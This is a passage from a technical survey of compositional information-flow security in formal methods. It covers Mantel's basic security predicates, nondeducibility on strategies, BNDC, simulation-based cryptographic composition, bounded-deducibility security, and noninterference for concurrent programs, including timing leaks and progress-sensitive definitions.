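A component with no confidential events satisfies all six BSPs, since there is nothing to perturb. A component with no visible events satisfies R, BSD, FCD and FCI, because the observer sees nothing that a perturbation could change. Such a component also satisfies BSI if it accepts every confidential event at any time, and BSIA if ρ includes all confidential and neutral events.

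This gives designers a way to include untrusted software. A program that takes part only in high events satisfies separability, PSP and noninference, even if it contains a Trojan horse. If it accepts all inputs, it also satisfies GNI and forward correctability. Brackin and colleagues derived a similar rule from restrictiveness, but this one covers other properties too.

Other properties emerge when components are composed. The simplest cases, such as McLean's result for separability combined with noninference, follow from the implication ordering. Mantel credits Zakinthinos and Lee with earlier results of this kind.

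His own result applies to larger systems. Suppose every component satisfies BSD and BSI, no event belongs to more than two components, and corrections pass in at most one direction between any two components. Then the whole system satisfies BSD and BSI, even if its connections form a ring of three or more components.

In a ring of three components, the first two together exchange corrections with the third in both directions, so the pair needs FCI to meet the fourth condition. The pair satisfies the required form of FCI, even though nobody has proved FCI for any component, because at most two components take part in any visible event. The third can delay its corrections until after the event, so corrections never travel all the way around the ring before it. Zakinthinos and Lee had already found that GNI survives if every feedback path contains at least three components, and Mantel obtains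 this result as a special case.

The limit of two components per event matters. Suppose A sends pings to B, B sends pongs to a third parity machine D, and D sends similar messages back to A. If one *stop* could reach all three machines at once, every message would add to two counts and every secret to one. The number of *odd* reports would be odd exactly when the number of secrets was odd, so the ring would leak just as A and B do. Under Mantel's assumptions, A can stop only B, and B must stop D with a separate signal. Between the two signals, D can send A a message that only D still counts, which hides the secret. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to components that all react to a common clock tick.

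### Proving the building blocks

Checking every trace of a real system directly is hard, so Mantel's *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties* gives conditions on single steps of a state machine. As in a proof of restrictiveness, the engineer looks for a suitable relation between states. If *s* is related to *t*, then *t* must be able to match any non-confidential step from *s*, possibly with extra or missing neutral events, and the resulting states must again be related. BSD and BSI each need one more condition:

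- For BSD, whenever a confidential event leads from *s* to *s*′, the new state *s*′ must be related to *s*.
- For BSI, every state *s* must allow every confidential event, and *s* must be related to a state that follows.

For the original mail counter, we can define the state as the number of packets still waiting for receipts and relate every state to every other. If the lamp can flash in one state, the counter can match the flash from any other by first issuing the missing receipts. Both extra conditions also hold, so the counter satisfies BSD and BSI, and therefore GNI. The leaky counter's state must record whether a packet has ever arrived. The state before the first packet can match any visible behavior possible afterwards, as BSD requires. BSI requires the reverse, which fails because no state after a packet can match a green flash.

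These conditions are always sufficient for the corresponding BSPs, and in certain cases they are also necessary.

Mantel's thesis, *A uniform framework for the formal specification and verification of information flow security* (2003), extended the set to 14 BSPs, with an unwinding theorem for each. In *I-MAKS* (2018), Grewe, Mantel and colleagues reported checking the framework in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They found and repaired one incorrect step in the handwritten proof of the zipping lemma, though the lemma itself was correct.

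The machine-checked version of the lemma, from the thesis, also places weaker requirements on the components. It uses BSIA instead of BSI and requires each component to accept only those confidential events that the other uses for corrections. The composition theorems cover 11 of the 14 BSPs. The three exceptions are D, I and a variant of I for admissible events, which all allow corrections before the perturbation. The theorems therefore don't cover the weaker version of GNI when it is expressed as a combination of D and I, although McLean's theorems cover his own formulation of it.

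Mantel and Sabelfeld (2002) also connected the framework to programs in *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs*. They translate programs in a small multi-threaded language into state machines and express their security using BSD and BSI. A program satisfies an established security condition for that language exactly when its translation is secure in MAKS. A distributed system is secure if each of its threads is secure. Designers can therefore use checks made for a programming language on one part of a system and proofs about abstract machines on another.

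### Probability and other omissions

MAKS, like the properties it describes, is possibilistic, so a composite can satisfy forward correctability and still leak information. Suppose A and C exchange messages between *stop* and C's report in only one run out of a thousand. In the other 999, their reports match exactly when the number of secrets before *stop* was even. An observer who assumes this always holds will be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. The zipping lemma guarantees that a trace hiding the secret exists, but it gives no lower bound on the trace's probability. In 2002 Mantel pointed to Jan Jürjens's composition results for a probabilistic model suitable only for synchronous systems.

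The traces are also finite, so the framework doesn't directly cover what an observer could learn from a run that never ends. Grewe and colleagues mention a later variant for such systems. They also compare MAKS with Bounded-Deducibility Security, an Isabelle/HOL framework that lets a system release some secrets deliberately. Researchers had used that framework to verify a conference management system and a social media platform. Nobody had yet used the machine-checked version of MAKS in a comparable case study, though Grewe and colleagues were confident it would be suitable.

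## Definitions that allow for reactive users, hostile surroundings and controlled release

GNI and similar properties compare fixed sequences of high inputs. But a high user can choose each input after seeing the system's earlier outputs, as the cleared accomplice did by waiting for the coin *r* and then cancelling it. A neighbouring component can react in the same way, so several later definitions allow for such reactions.

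### Nondeducibility on strategies

Wittbold and Johnson (1990), in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems*, described a system that hides every high input and still lets a high user send messages to a low one. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, write it as a short program that repeats four steps:

1. Choose a bit *x* that the low user can't predict.
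2. Send *x* to the high user.
3. Wait for a bit *y* from the high user.
4. Publish *x* + *y* (modulo 2) to the low user.

The bit *x* is a one-time key that encrypts *y*. Whatever the low user sees, *y* could have been 0 or 1, so the program satisfies nondeducibility and the weaker version of GNI. But the high user sees *x* before replying, and can send a secret bit *z* by replying with *y* = *x* + *z*. The program then publishes *x* + *x* + *z* = *z*.

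| Secret bit *z* | Key *x* | High user's reply *y* | Published bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The secret itself never enters the program, so hiding all the high inputs is not enough to protect it. (McCullough's stricter version of GNI does reject the program. A different *y* would need a different *x* to hide it, and *x* comes first.)

Wittbold and Johnson therefore protect the high user's strategy, meaning the rule that determines each input from what the user has seen and done so far. Nondeducibility on strategies requires that every low observation be possible under every high strategy. In the notation of Halpern and Petride, let Σ_*H* be the set of traces that the system can produce when the high user follows strategy *H*. The condition is then:

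- For every trace σ of the system and every strategy *H*, some trace in Σ_*H* has the same low events as σ.

The program above fails because a high user who always replies with *y* = *x* makes it publish only zeros. A low user who sees a 1 can rule out that strategy.

Whether a system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies depends on which strategies the evaluator considers. Halpern and Petride describe a system with only one possible high strategy, which is to copy the low user's previous input. This system satisfies the definition trivially, since there is no other strategy to distinguish from this one. Every separable system satisfies the definition, but this system satisfies it without being separable.

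Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that strategies can be ignored if the program is deterministic. The inputs to such a program determine its outputs, so a strategy amounts to a list of inputs that the user could have written down beforehand. According to *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* by Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), protecting inputs and protecting strategies are different requirements if everyone shares a clock, but the same requirement in asynchronous systems. Without a shared clock, the low user can't be sure that the high user had time to react before the next output. Wittbold and Johnson's program removes this doubt by waiting for the high user's reply.

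Timing also matters for composition. Jonathan Millen studied this kind of problem for synchronous machines in 1990, and McLean reported in 1994 that "asynchronous composition" preserves nondeducibility on strategies. This guarantee is narrower than the one for restrictiveness, which covers any hook-up.

The parity machines A and B show why the timing of a connection matters. Suppose no high user can guarantee that a reaction arrives before *stop*. A can then send *stop* immediately after sending a ping, so both of its reports are possible under every strategy. The same is true of B if *stop* arrives right after a pong. Both machines therefore satisfy nondeducibility on strategies.

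If messages between the two components arrive instantly, differing reports rule out the strategy of never sending a secret, so the composite fails. If the return line can delay pongs, the composite passes, as it did for GNI. A designer who relies on this property has to know both that the other component has it and how the connection delivers messages.

O'Neill and colleagues also assume that the high user always answers eventually, so a program that reads a high input and then publishes a 1 is secure. But if the high user can refuse to answer, anyone who sees the 1 learns that an input arrived. Rafnsson, Hedin and Sabelfeld point out in *Securing Interactive Programs* (2012) that earlier research generally assumed surroundings that are always ready to supply input. They found that programs that are secure under that assumption can leak the presence of an input, and that concurrency can magnify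 such a leak until it reveals a whole secret.

### Nondeducibility on composition

In the 1990s, Riccardo Focardi and Roberto Gorrieri put the surroundings into the definition itself. They used process algebra, a family of notations in which the components and their users are all processes. Let *E* | Π be the process *E* running in parallel with a high process Π, and let \ *H* mean that no further high events can take place with the outside. *E* satisfies nondeducibility on composition if, for every high process Π,

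(*E* | Π) \ *H* ≈ *E* \ *H*.

In other words, the low user can't tell whether *E* is interacting with Π or has no high user at all.

The strength of this definition depends on the relation ≈. If ≈ only requires the same low traces, the definition is much like noninference. Parallel composition then preserves it, as it does noninference, because each component can produce its low events without any high ones. The definition also shares noninference's weakness of accepting the leaky mail counter.

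The stricter version, BNDC, uses bisimulation, which also compares what each process can still do at every point. The leaky counter fails because it can never flash green again after receiving a packet. The original counter also fails, because sending a message in this notation requires a receiver to accept it. A high user can therefore hand in a packet, refuse the receipt and stop the lamp.

Despite its strictness, BNDC can fail when processes are combined. Suppose process P begins with the low event *start* and then takes one of two branches. On the first, it waits for a high event *key* and then flashes a lamp. On the second, an internal choice determines whether it flashes the lamp or stops permanently. Process Q performs the low event *open* and then sends a *key*.

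P and Q both satisfy BNDC. The surroundings decide what P does on its first branch, but its second branch can produce the same behaviour without them. When P and Q run together, P can reach a state in which it will flash, but only after *open*. If a high user also offers a key, P could use that key and flash before *open*, so this state no longer exists. Bisimulation detects this difference, so the combination fails BNDC.

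P is flawed because it can enter an insecure state. Once it has taken the first branch, the key alone determines whether the lamp flashes. Focardi and Sabina Rossi's persistent BNDC excludes such processes by requiring every reachable state to satisfy BNDC. Parallel composition preserves both this property and a stricter one, strong BNDC, under which no high event may change what the low user can see afterwards. Strong BNDC is process algebra's closest counterpart to restrictiveness.

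The persistent version is also easier to check, because the engineer doesn't have to try every possible Π. The engineer only has to compare, in each reachable state, how the process looks to the low user when high events happen unseen and when they are blocked. High users and purely high programs need no proof, since the definition already covers them. Any other component that takes part in low events must have the persistent property itself.

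### Security by comparison with an ideal system

Cryptographers also quantify over surroundings, but they compare a component with an ideal version of itself, as in Ran Canetti's universal composability and Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner's reactive simulatability.

In the ideal version of a private message channel, a trusted party carries each message to its receiver and reveals only the message's length to the adversary. The real version encrypts the message and sends it over a public network. The real channel is secure if, for every adversary attacking it, there is a simulator attacking the ideal one such that no environment can tell the two situations apart. The environment supplies the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the adversary throughout. The simulator can encrypt a string of zeros of the right length and show the result to the adversary. This works because any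 environment that could distinguish the two situations could be used to break the encryption.

The definition must allow a tiny chance of error. Backes and Pfitzmann (2005) point out in *Computational Probabilistic Non-Interference* that an adversary with unlimited computing power can break any public-key scheme by encrypting every possible message and comparing the results. Even an adversary with limited power might guess correctly. These definitions therefore consider only adversaries with realistic computing power and require their chance of success to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length.

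The composition theorem says that a secure real component can replace the ideal one inside any larger system. Its proof has a simple core:

1. Suppose some environment could tell the larger system with the real component from the same system with the ideal one.
2. Treat that environment and the rest of the larger system as a single new environment.
3. The new environment could tell the real component from the ideal one, which contradicts the component's own proof.

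If a system contains several such components, we can replace them one at a time. If each of *q* replacements can be detected with an advantage of at most ε, the total advantage is at most *q*ε. *The IITM Model* presents composition theorems that do not depend on details such as how machines address one another or how an adversary takes them over.

Backes and Pfitzmann connect this approach to noninterference. They model the high and low users as separate machines that can react to what they see. No information flows from the high user to the low user if the low user's view does not help distinguish any two behaviours of the high user, except with negligible probability. They prove that if an ideal system satisfies this definition, so does any real system that securely implements it. One can therefore prove noninterference for a simple system without cryptography and then add the cryptography.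 Their example is a firewall that lets two honest users communicate while shielding them from everyone else.

The theorem doesn't make an insecure design secure, though. If an engineer builds perfect implementations of the ideal machines A and B and connects them, the result faithfully implements the ideal composite, including the leak. Someone still has to analyze the ideal composite. The theorem lets them do this using only the ideal descriptions of the components, and a proof for one implementation holds whatever the other components are.

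The basic theorem doesn't allow a component to share hidden state with the rest of the system, because it assumes that the two interact only through the component's official inputs and outputs. Suppose the message channel and a billing program use the same decryption key, and the billing program decrypts whatever it receives and displays the result. An adversary can copy a message from the channel, submit it as a bill and read it. Step 2 of the proof fails here because an environment without the channel's key can't simulate the billing program. In 2003, Canetti and Tal Rabin proved a version of the theorem for joint state, which requires a separate proof that many sessions can safely share the key or other state.

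### Permitting some information to get out

Many systems have to reveal something about their secrets. An election must publish its result, for example, which already violates noninterference. Bounded-deducibility (BD) security, the Isabelle/HOL framework that Grewe and colleagues compared with MAKS, lets the designer state how much may get out. A policy has four parts:

- the *observations*, which are what the observer sees of a trace
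- the *secrets*, which are the confidential values that a trace produces
- the *bound* B, a relation between sequences of secrets that the observer must not be able to tell apart
- the *trigger* T, a condition that ends the protection once it occurs

A system is secure if, whenever a trace does not contain the trigger and B relates its secrets to another sequence of secrets, some trace has that other sequence and the same observations. In an election, B could relate any two lists of votes with the same totals. The observer may then learn the totals but nothing else about the votes.

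Bauereiss and Popescu (2025), in *Compositional BD Security*, give a machine-checked theorem for two components that communicate by taking certain steps together. Its main conditions are:

- Every communicating step produces an observation.
- When two steps take place together, their observations match. Either both steps produce secrets, which must also match, or neither does.
- Conversely, if the observations of two communicating steps match, and any secrets they produce match as well, the steps can take place together.
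- The second component produces secrets only when it communicates with the first.

The proof starts with a trace of the composite and an alternative sequence of secrets that the composite's bound allows. It splits both between the components. Because each component is secure, it has a trace with its share of the new secrets and unchanged observations. The observations and secrets of the communicating steps still match, so the two new traces can be combined into a trace of the composite. The observations record every communication, so neither component can add or remove a message the way A and B did with their pings and pongs.

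The composite's policy follows from the policies of its parts. Its bound allows one sequence of secrets to replace another only if, however we split the first between the components, we can split the second so that each component's bound allows its share of the change. The composite's protection ends as soon as either component's trigger occurs. Bauereiss and Popescu note that the resulting policy is often not the most natural statement of what users want, so they add a theorem for restating it, possibly in a slightly weaker form. Another theorem combines the guarantees for two independent sources of secrets and rules out leaks from collusion between them.

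They developed these results while extending their proofs for CoSMed, a prototype social media platform, to its distributed version, CoSMeDis. They used a version of the theorem for any number of components to lift confidentiality properties from the individual nodes to the network. The condition on the second component suits a post that originates at one node and reaches another only through communication between them. The proofs cover the platform's functional kernel, but not all the software around it. The method also requires the designer to know more about neighbouring components than simulation-based security does, because the designer has to show that both sides classify each shared message in matching ways.

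Guttman and Rowe (2015), in *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, get a similar result from the layout of a system. They treat the system as a graph of locations joined by channels. A cut is a set of channels that separates the source of the secrets from the observer. If someone watching every channel in the cut could learn only a limited amount about the source, nobody beyond the cut can learn more. A designer can then change everything beyond the cut, as long as the possible behaviour on the cut's channels stays the same. Their examples include a corporate firewall and a voting system that combines results from several precincts.

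For the parity machines, the channels that carry A's pings, pongs, *stop* and report form a cut between the secrets and everyone else. Someone who watched all of these channels could subtract the pings and pongs from A's count and learn whether the number of secrets before *stop* was odd. The cut principle therefore limits A's leak to that one bit, whereas GNI certifies that A leaks nothing. The one-bit limit still holds when the engineer connects A to any component that leaves the possible behaviour on those channels unchanged.

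## Concurrent programs: secure threads that leak when run together

The models so far assume that components influence each other only by exchanging events. But threads, the parts of a program that run concurrently, read and write the same variables and take turns on the same processor, and the order of those turns alone can reveal a secret.

### Two threads and one public variable

In a program, variables take the place of events. A high variable holds a secret, and an untrusted observer can read a low one. Sudbrock (2014), in *Compositional and Scheduler-Independent Information Flow Security*, gives an example with two threads, which we can write with a high variable *secret* and a low variable *result*, each 0 or 1:

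- The first thread waits two steps if *secret* is 1 and one step if it is 0. Then it writes 1 to *result*.
- The second thread waits two steps. Then it writes 0 to *result*.

Each thread is secure when it runs alone, because the first always leaves *result* at 1 and the second always leaves it at 0. The threads send each other no messages, so they lack the kind of feedback that made the parity machines insecure when combined.

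Suppose the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, alternates between them and starts with the first. Testing the secret takes one step, as does each wait or write.

| Turn | Thread | If *secret* = 1 | If *secret* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | tests *secret* | tests *secret* |
| 2 | second | waits | waits |
| 3 | first | waits | waits |
| 4 | second | waits | waits |
| 5 | first | waits | writes 1 |
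| 6 | second | writes 0 | writes 0 |
| 7 | first | writes 1 | (finished) |
| | Final *result* | 1 | 0 |

The program has copied the secret into the public variable. The secret affects how long the first thread takes, and so which thread writes last. This is called an internal timing leak. The observer doesn't need a clock, because the difference in timing changes the variable's final value.

Research on the problem goes back to Smith and Volpano's 1998 paper, *Secure information flow in a multi-threaded imperative language*. They had already developed a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check, for single-threaded programs. They found that these rules no longer guaranteed noninterference when several threads ran together, so they added restrictions, including a ban on high variables in the condition of a *while* loop. Under the stricter rules, the set of possible final values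 of the low variables does not depend on the high ones.

The two threads above still pass because the secret controls only a wait, and neither write depends on it directly. The guarantee also holds if the scheduler may choose any order, since *result* can then end as 0 or 1 whatever the secret is.

A real scheduler, however, does not produce every order. It removes traces, as the designer did by adding a rule to the mail counter, and some of those traces were hiding the secret. A different scheduler might hide it again. For example, if each thread runs for 50 steps at a time, the first finishes before the second starts, and *result* is always 0. (Sudbrock gives the constant value as *true*, which corresponds to 1, but the second thread writes last.) The same program can therefore be secure on one machine and insecure on another.

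Volpano and Smith show in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language* that choosing threads at random doesn't solve the problem either. In their version, the first thread waits two steps if the secret is 1 and doesn't wait if it is 0. The second waits one step. A coin toss decides which thread runs next.

- If the secret is 0, each thread needs two steps, so either write is equally likely to come last. *Result* ends as 1 with probability 1/2.
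- If the secret is 1, the first thread needs four steps and the second still needs two. The first thread writes last unless it wins at least four of the first five tosses, which has probability 6/32. *Result* therefore ends as 1 with probability 13/16.

Longer waits make the leak more reliable. If the first thread waits either twenty steps or none, depending on the secret, and the second always waits ten, *result* ends up as 1 about 97.5 percent of the time when the secret is 1 and about 0.3 percent of the time when it is 0.

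### Hiding the delay from other threads

Volpano and Smith considered banning high variables from the conditions of *if* statements as well, but thought this would probably be too burdensome. Instead, they added a command called *protect*, which makes a block of code run as one uninterrupted step. A programmer has to use it for every *if* statement or counted loop whose condition involves a high variable.

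With *protect*, the first thread takes two steps whatever the secret is, one for the whole *if* statement and one for the write. *Result* then ends as 1 with probability 1/2 in both cases.

Their proof compares two runs that start with the same low values. Each thread moves in lockstep across the two runs, so the same choices by the scheduler lead to the same low values. Each choice also has the same probability in both runs, so the final low values have the same joint distribution. The proof excludes *while* loops from protected blocks because a loop that never ended would freeze every other thread.

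The guarantee covers only observers inside the program. Volpano and Smith had in mind downloaded code running on a trusted computer, which can deny the code access to a clock. One of their examples is a known attack that recovers a secret cryptographic key by timing the calculations that use it. If the calculation runs in a protected loop, it appears to other threads as a single step. Someone outside the program could still time it, and the result might depend on details such as the processor's cache, which their model leaves out.

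Smith's *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow* later introduced a more flexible rule. Its type system tracks which variables a command may change and what the command's running time may depend on. A command whose running time depends on a secret is allowed as long as no write to a low variable follows it in the same thread. The first thread above breaks this rule, but a thread that works only with high variables can use them in any loop.

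### Strong security

These rules assume one particular way of choosing which thread runs next. In *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs*, Sabelfeld and Sands wanted a definition that would hold under any scheduler, since a programming language usually doesn't specify one. Their definition, now known as strong security, explicitly requires the lockstep behaviour found in Volpano and Smith's proof.

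Write *m* =_L *n* if two memories *m* and *n* have the same low values, and ⟨*C*, *m*⟩ → ⟨*C*′, *m*′⟩ if one step of the command *C* turns *m* into *m*′ and leaves *C*′ still to do. For threads that do not create others, two commands *C* and *D* match if the following holds in both directions:

- For all memories *m* =_L *n*, if ⟨*C*, *m*⟩ → ⟨*C*′, *m*′⟩, then ⟨*D*, *n*⟩ → ⟨*D*′, *n*′⟩ for some *D*′ and *n*′ such that *m*′ =_L *n*′ and *C*′ matches *D*′.

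A thread is strongly secure if it matches itself, and the first thread does not. If it starts in two memories that differ only in the secret, with *result* at 0 in both, then by its third step it has written 1 in one memory but is still waiting in the other, so the low values differ. If we lengthen the shorter wait to two steps, the thread is strongly secure, and *result* always ends as 1 under the alternating scheduler.

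Strongly secure threads can run together safely for the following reason:

1. Run the whole program in two memories that have the same low values.
2. The scheduler picks a thread. If its choice depends only on low information, it is equally likely to pick the same thread in both runs.
3. That thread takes matching steps, so the low values stay the same and the rest of the thread still matches.
4. The other threads still match too, because the definition covers every pair of memories with the same low values, including the two that the last step produced.
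5. The same argument applies to the next step.

Step 4 makes the property composable because the definition allows for any change that other threads might make to shared variables between two of a thread's steps. The idea is close to restrictiveness, but a restrictive machine may add or omit high outputs to hide a secret. A strongly secure thread can't add or omit even a wait, because every step uses up a turn.

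Strong security is also the condition that Mantel and Sabelfeld translated into basic security predicates.

### What strong security rejects

Strong security requires a thread's running time to be independent of secrets even if the thread never writes a low variable. A thread that sorts a confidential list fails this requirement if some lists take longer than others. A programmer can pad every branch to the length of the longest, but the program then always takes as long as its slowest case. Padding also equalizes only the number of steps in the model, and the same number of steps may take different amounts of real time.

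The scheduler can make a public value depend on when the sorting thread finishes. Suppose two other threads are waiting to write 0 and 1 to *result*, and the scheduler lets the sorting thread finish first. If the number of steps so far is even, it runs the thread that writes 0 first. Otherwise, it runs the thread that writes 1 first. An observer can then tell from the final value of *result* whether the sorting took an odd or even number of steps. According to Sudbrock, Sabelfeld proved in 2003 that strong security is the weakest composable property that guarantees security for a natural class of schedulers.

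Considering different schedulers avoids this result. Sudbrock's *FSI-security* allows running times to depend on secrets as long as public outputs do not, so it accepts more programs. It is composable and works for "robust" schedulers, including round-robin schedulers, which give each thread a turn in order, and lottery schedulers, which draw the next thread at random. The odd-even scheduler is not robust, because the length of a purely private thread changes the order of the public ones. To use FSI-security, an evaluator therefore has to know that the scheduler is robust.

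In 2003, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced another approach, which requires public inputs to determine public outputs completely. This rules out the race between the two writes under any scheduler. It also rules out races that don't involve secrets, such as two threads printing public messages in an unpredictable order.

In *Noninterfering Schedulers*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow define noninterference for schedulers and prove that a possibilistically secure program is also probabilistically secure under any scheduler that satisfies their definition. The result requires a stricter notion of possibilistic security than comparing the sets of possible final values, because Volpano and Smith's threads pass that test and still leak when a coin toss decides which thread runs at each step.

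### Assumptions, guarantees and a locked variable

Strong security also rejects threads because of things that their neighbours will never do. Suppose that a program has a low variable called *scratch*, which threads may use only while they hold a lock. Only one thread can hold the lock at a time. One thread does the following:

1. It takes the lock.
2. It copies *secret* into *scratch*.
3. It uses *scratch* in a private calculation.
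4. It sets *scratch* to 0.
5. It releases the lock.

A second thread takes the same lock, copies *scratch* into *result* and releases the lock. If *scratch* starts at 0, the second thread always reads 0, so nothing leaks. But the first thread is not strongly secure, because after step 2 a low variable depends on the secret. The definition assumes that another thread might read *scratch* at that moment.

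Mantel, Sands and Sudbrock (2011), in *Assumptions and guarantees for compositional noninterference*, observe that programmers combine threads that follow an agreed protocol for using data, so their definition takes this protocol into account. Each thread has assumptions about other threads' access to shared variables and guarantees about its own. In the example, the first thread assumes that, while it holds the lock, no other thread reads *scratch*, and every thread guarantees not to read *scratch* without the lock.

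While the assumption is in force, the comparison of low values can ignore *scratch*. It must include *scratch* again when the thread releases the lock, but by then the variable is 0 in both runs. If the programmer forgot step 4, the thread would correctly fail the test.

Assumptions about what other threads write are useful too. Suppose a thread sets a high variable to 0 and then copies it into a low one. A check that ignores the order of the commands rejects the copy because the source is high. A check that takes the order into account can accept it because the variable contains no secret at that point, but this is sound only if no other thread writes a secret into the variable between the two commands. Mantel and colleagues regard the pessimism of earlier composable definitions as a serious drawback, and they used assumptions to build the first type system for concurrent programs that takes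 the order of commands into account and has a soundness proof.

The assumptions concern only access to variables. Unlike secrecy, they are requirements on single traces, so an engineer can use standard methods to check whether a thread ever reads *scratch* without the lock.

Sudbrock proves that the property is composable if all the assumptions and guarantees are valid, so someone has to check that they are. A lock works by convention, so a thread that never acquires it can still read *scratch* between steps 2 and 4. One such thread invalidates the security proofs of all the threads that relied on the lock, even though those threads have not changed.

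The definition still compares runs step by step, so the first thread must not hold the lock longer when the secret is 1. Sudbrock later combined the definition with FSI-security to relax this requirement as well.

Researchers have checked much of this theory by machine. Grewe, Mantel and Schoepe (2014) checked the theory for the 2011 definition in *A Formalization of Assumptions and Guarantees for Compositional Noninterference*. In *Formal Verification of Language-Based Concurrent Noninterference*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow used Isabelle/HOL to compare many variants of noninterference by how much each one protects and how severely it restricts the programmer. From this comparison they derived an algorithm that uses the properties of a program's parts to prove the whole program secure.

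### Separation logics for secrecy

Assumptions about named variables are hard to use in programs that create and pass around data structures while they run. Separation logic handles such programs by treating access to memory as something a thread owns. Each thread's proof lists the parts of memory that the thread owns, and no two threads can own the same part at once. Data protected by a lock belongs to whichever thread holds the lock, or to the lock itself when no thread does. In the *scratch* example, there would be no way to prove that the second thread may read the variable without the lock, so the access guarantees no longer need a separate argument.

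To prove secrecy, the logic has to describe two runs at once. A value counts as low if it is the same in both runs. The lock in the example could have the condition that *scratch* is low whenever no thread holds the lock. The first thread may break this condition while it owns *scratch* but must restore it before releasing the lock.

Three such logics differ mainly in how they deal with timing:

- *SecCSL*, by Gidon Ernst and Toby Murray (2019), covers programs with pointers and arrays, and lets the secrecy of one value depend on another, such as a flag that marks a message as confidential. It prevents timing leaks between threads by forbidding the program to branch on secrets. A tool called SecC applies the logic automatically to a subset of the C language.
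- *SeLoC*, by Dan Frumin, Robbert Krebbers and Lars Birkedal (2021), covers programs that coordinate through single indivisible operations instead of locks, and programs that pass functions around as data. An engineer can use a type checker for the simple parts of a program and prove the difficult parts by hand, and the logic combines the results.
- *CommCSL*, by Marco Eilers, Thibault Dardinier and Peter Müller (2023), makes no assumptions about timing at all. A program may branch on secrets and take as long as it likes, provided that the order of the threads' changes to shared data doesn't affect what the program eventually publishes. A tool called HyperViper automates the proofs.

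All three logics have machine-checked soundness proofs, SeLoC's in the proof assistant Coq and the others in Isabelle/HOL. The proofs establish that each logic's rules are correct, but not that SecC and HyperViper implement those rules without errors.

In the two-thread example, the secret leaks because writing 0 and then 1 gives a different result from writing 1 and then 0, and CommCSL rejects the program for that reason. If the threads instead added 1 and 2 to a shared total, the total would rise by 3 in either order, so the secret delay would not affect it. The operations only need to commute with respect to what the program publishes. For example, two threads can safely append entries to a shared list in either order if the program publishes only the number of entries.

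The program must not publish the total before both threads have finished, because the intermediate value depends on timing. CommCSL therefore suits programs that divide up a calculation and combine the results at the end better than servers that have to publish something after every step. But its guarantee doesn't depend on how many steps a branch takes or how the processor's cache behaves, whereas the step-by-step definitions have to assume that these have no effect.

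### Secrets that stop a program

A secret can also determine whether a program continues. Suppose a program runs a loop until a secret value reaches zero and then prints a public message. If the loop never ends for some values of the secret, anyone who sees the message can rule those values out. To prevent this, a checker would have to either prove that every such loop ends or forbid loops that depend on secrets.

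Many practical tools accept the leak instead. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* lists Jif, Paragon, FlowCaml, JSFlow, the SPARK Examiner and the sequential version of LIO as tools that enforce *progress-insensitive noninterference* (PINI). Under PINI, changing the secret may cut the sequence of public outputs short but may not replace one output with another. Formally, for every run with one secret, there must be a run with the other secret such that one run's public outputs are an initial part of the other run's. *Progress-sensitive noninterference* (PSNI) requires the two sequences to be the same.

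A program that counts upwards in public and stops for good when it reaches a secret number satisfies progress-insensitive noninterference (PINI), because for any two different secrets, the shorter output is the beginning of the longer one. But anyone who sees where the program stops learns the secret number.

In 2014, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that PINI has a further weakness. Parallel composition is fair if it never keeps a component waiting forever, and they found that fair composition does not preserve PINI. Their counterexample has two programs:

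- Program A receives a secret number. If the number is even, A publishes 0. Otherwise it publishes nothing.
- Program B publishes 1.

A satisfies PINI because publishing nothing is an initial part of publishing 0. B satisfies the stronger PSNI because it has no secrets. When they run together, an even number can lead to the outputs 0 and then 1, while an odd number leads only to the output 1. These sequences differ in their first output, so neither is an initial part of the other, and the composite violates PINI.

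Fairness matters because an unfair scheduler could keep B waiting forever when the number is odd. The composite would then publish nothing, which under PINI matches any sequence. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that PINI is composable if the scheduler is allowed to do this, but a system that can leave one of its components waiting forever isn't much use.

The composite can leak more than A does alone, although a 0 reveals that the number is even in both cases. When A runs alone, an observer who has seen nothing can't be sure that the number is odd, because a 0 may still be on its way. B can confirm that it is odd if the timing is predictable. If A always has enough time to publish before B starts, the first output is 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.

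The two programs exchange no messages. In McLean's results, connecting systems side by side preserved every property in the table. However, neither fair side-by-side composition nor one-way connections preserve PINI. Composition can still break PINI when all the components except one satisfy PSNI, as B does here.

A designer who needs fair composition can require every component to satisfy PSNI, which Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove is preserved by general two-way connections, with or without fairness. The other option is to keep each PINI component in a part of the security lattice (the ordering of levels) that no other component uses, so that its lack of output can't be compared with another component's output.

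PSNI also has an exception, which arises when a machine's output is fed directly back to it as input. Suppose a machine that has received a private input must send a private output before it can publish anything. If a wire immediately returns each output as a new input, the machine never publishes. A queue in the return line solves the problem, because the machine can publish before it takes the next input. PINI still holds with the direct wire, but only because it allows the machine to never publish.

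PSNI also detects leaks that properties of finite traces miss. For example, a program might keep checking for private inputs and publish 0 once it finds none waiting. This program satisfies forward correctability because the 0 can still appear after any finite number of private inputs. But it violates PSNI because the 0 must eventually appear if there are no private inputs, while a high user can hold it back forever by sending one input after another.

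Neither condition would prevent the timing leak between the two threads at the start, even if the threads published their values as messages. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld leave timing out of their model and let the scheduler's free choices hide secrets, so both message orders count as possible whatever the secret is. An engineer who composes PSNI components still has to consider how the actual scheduler behaves.

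### Running one program after another

Components can leak even if they never run at the same time. In sequential composition, the second program starts when the first one ends, so an observer who sees the second start learns that the first has finished.

In *Conservation of CSP Noninterference Security under Sequential Composition*, Noce proves that sequential composition preserves noninterference under certain assumptions, and shows with machine-checked counterexamples that two of these assumptions are necessary.

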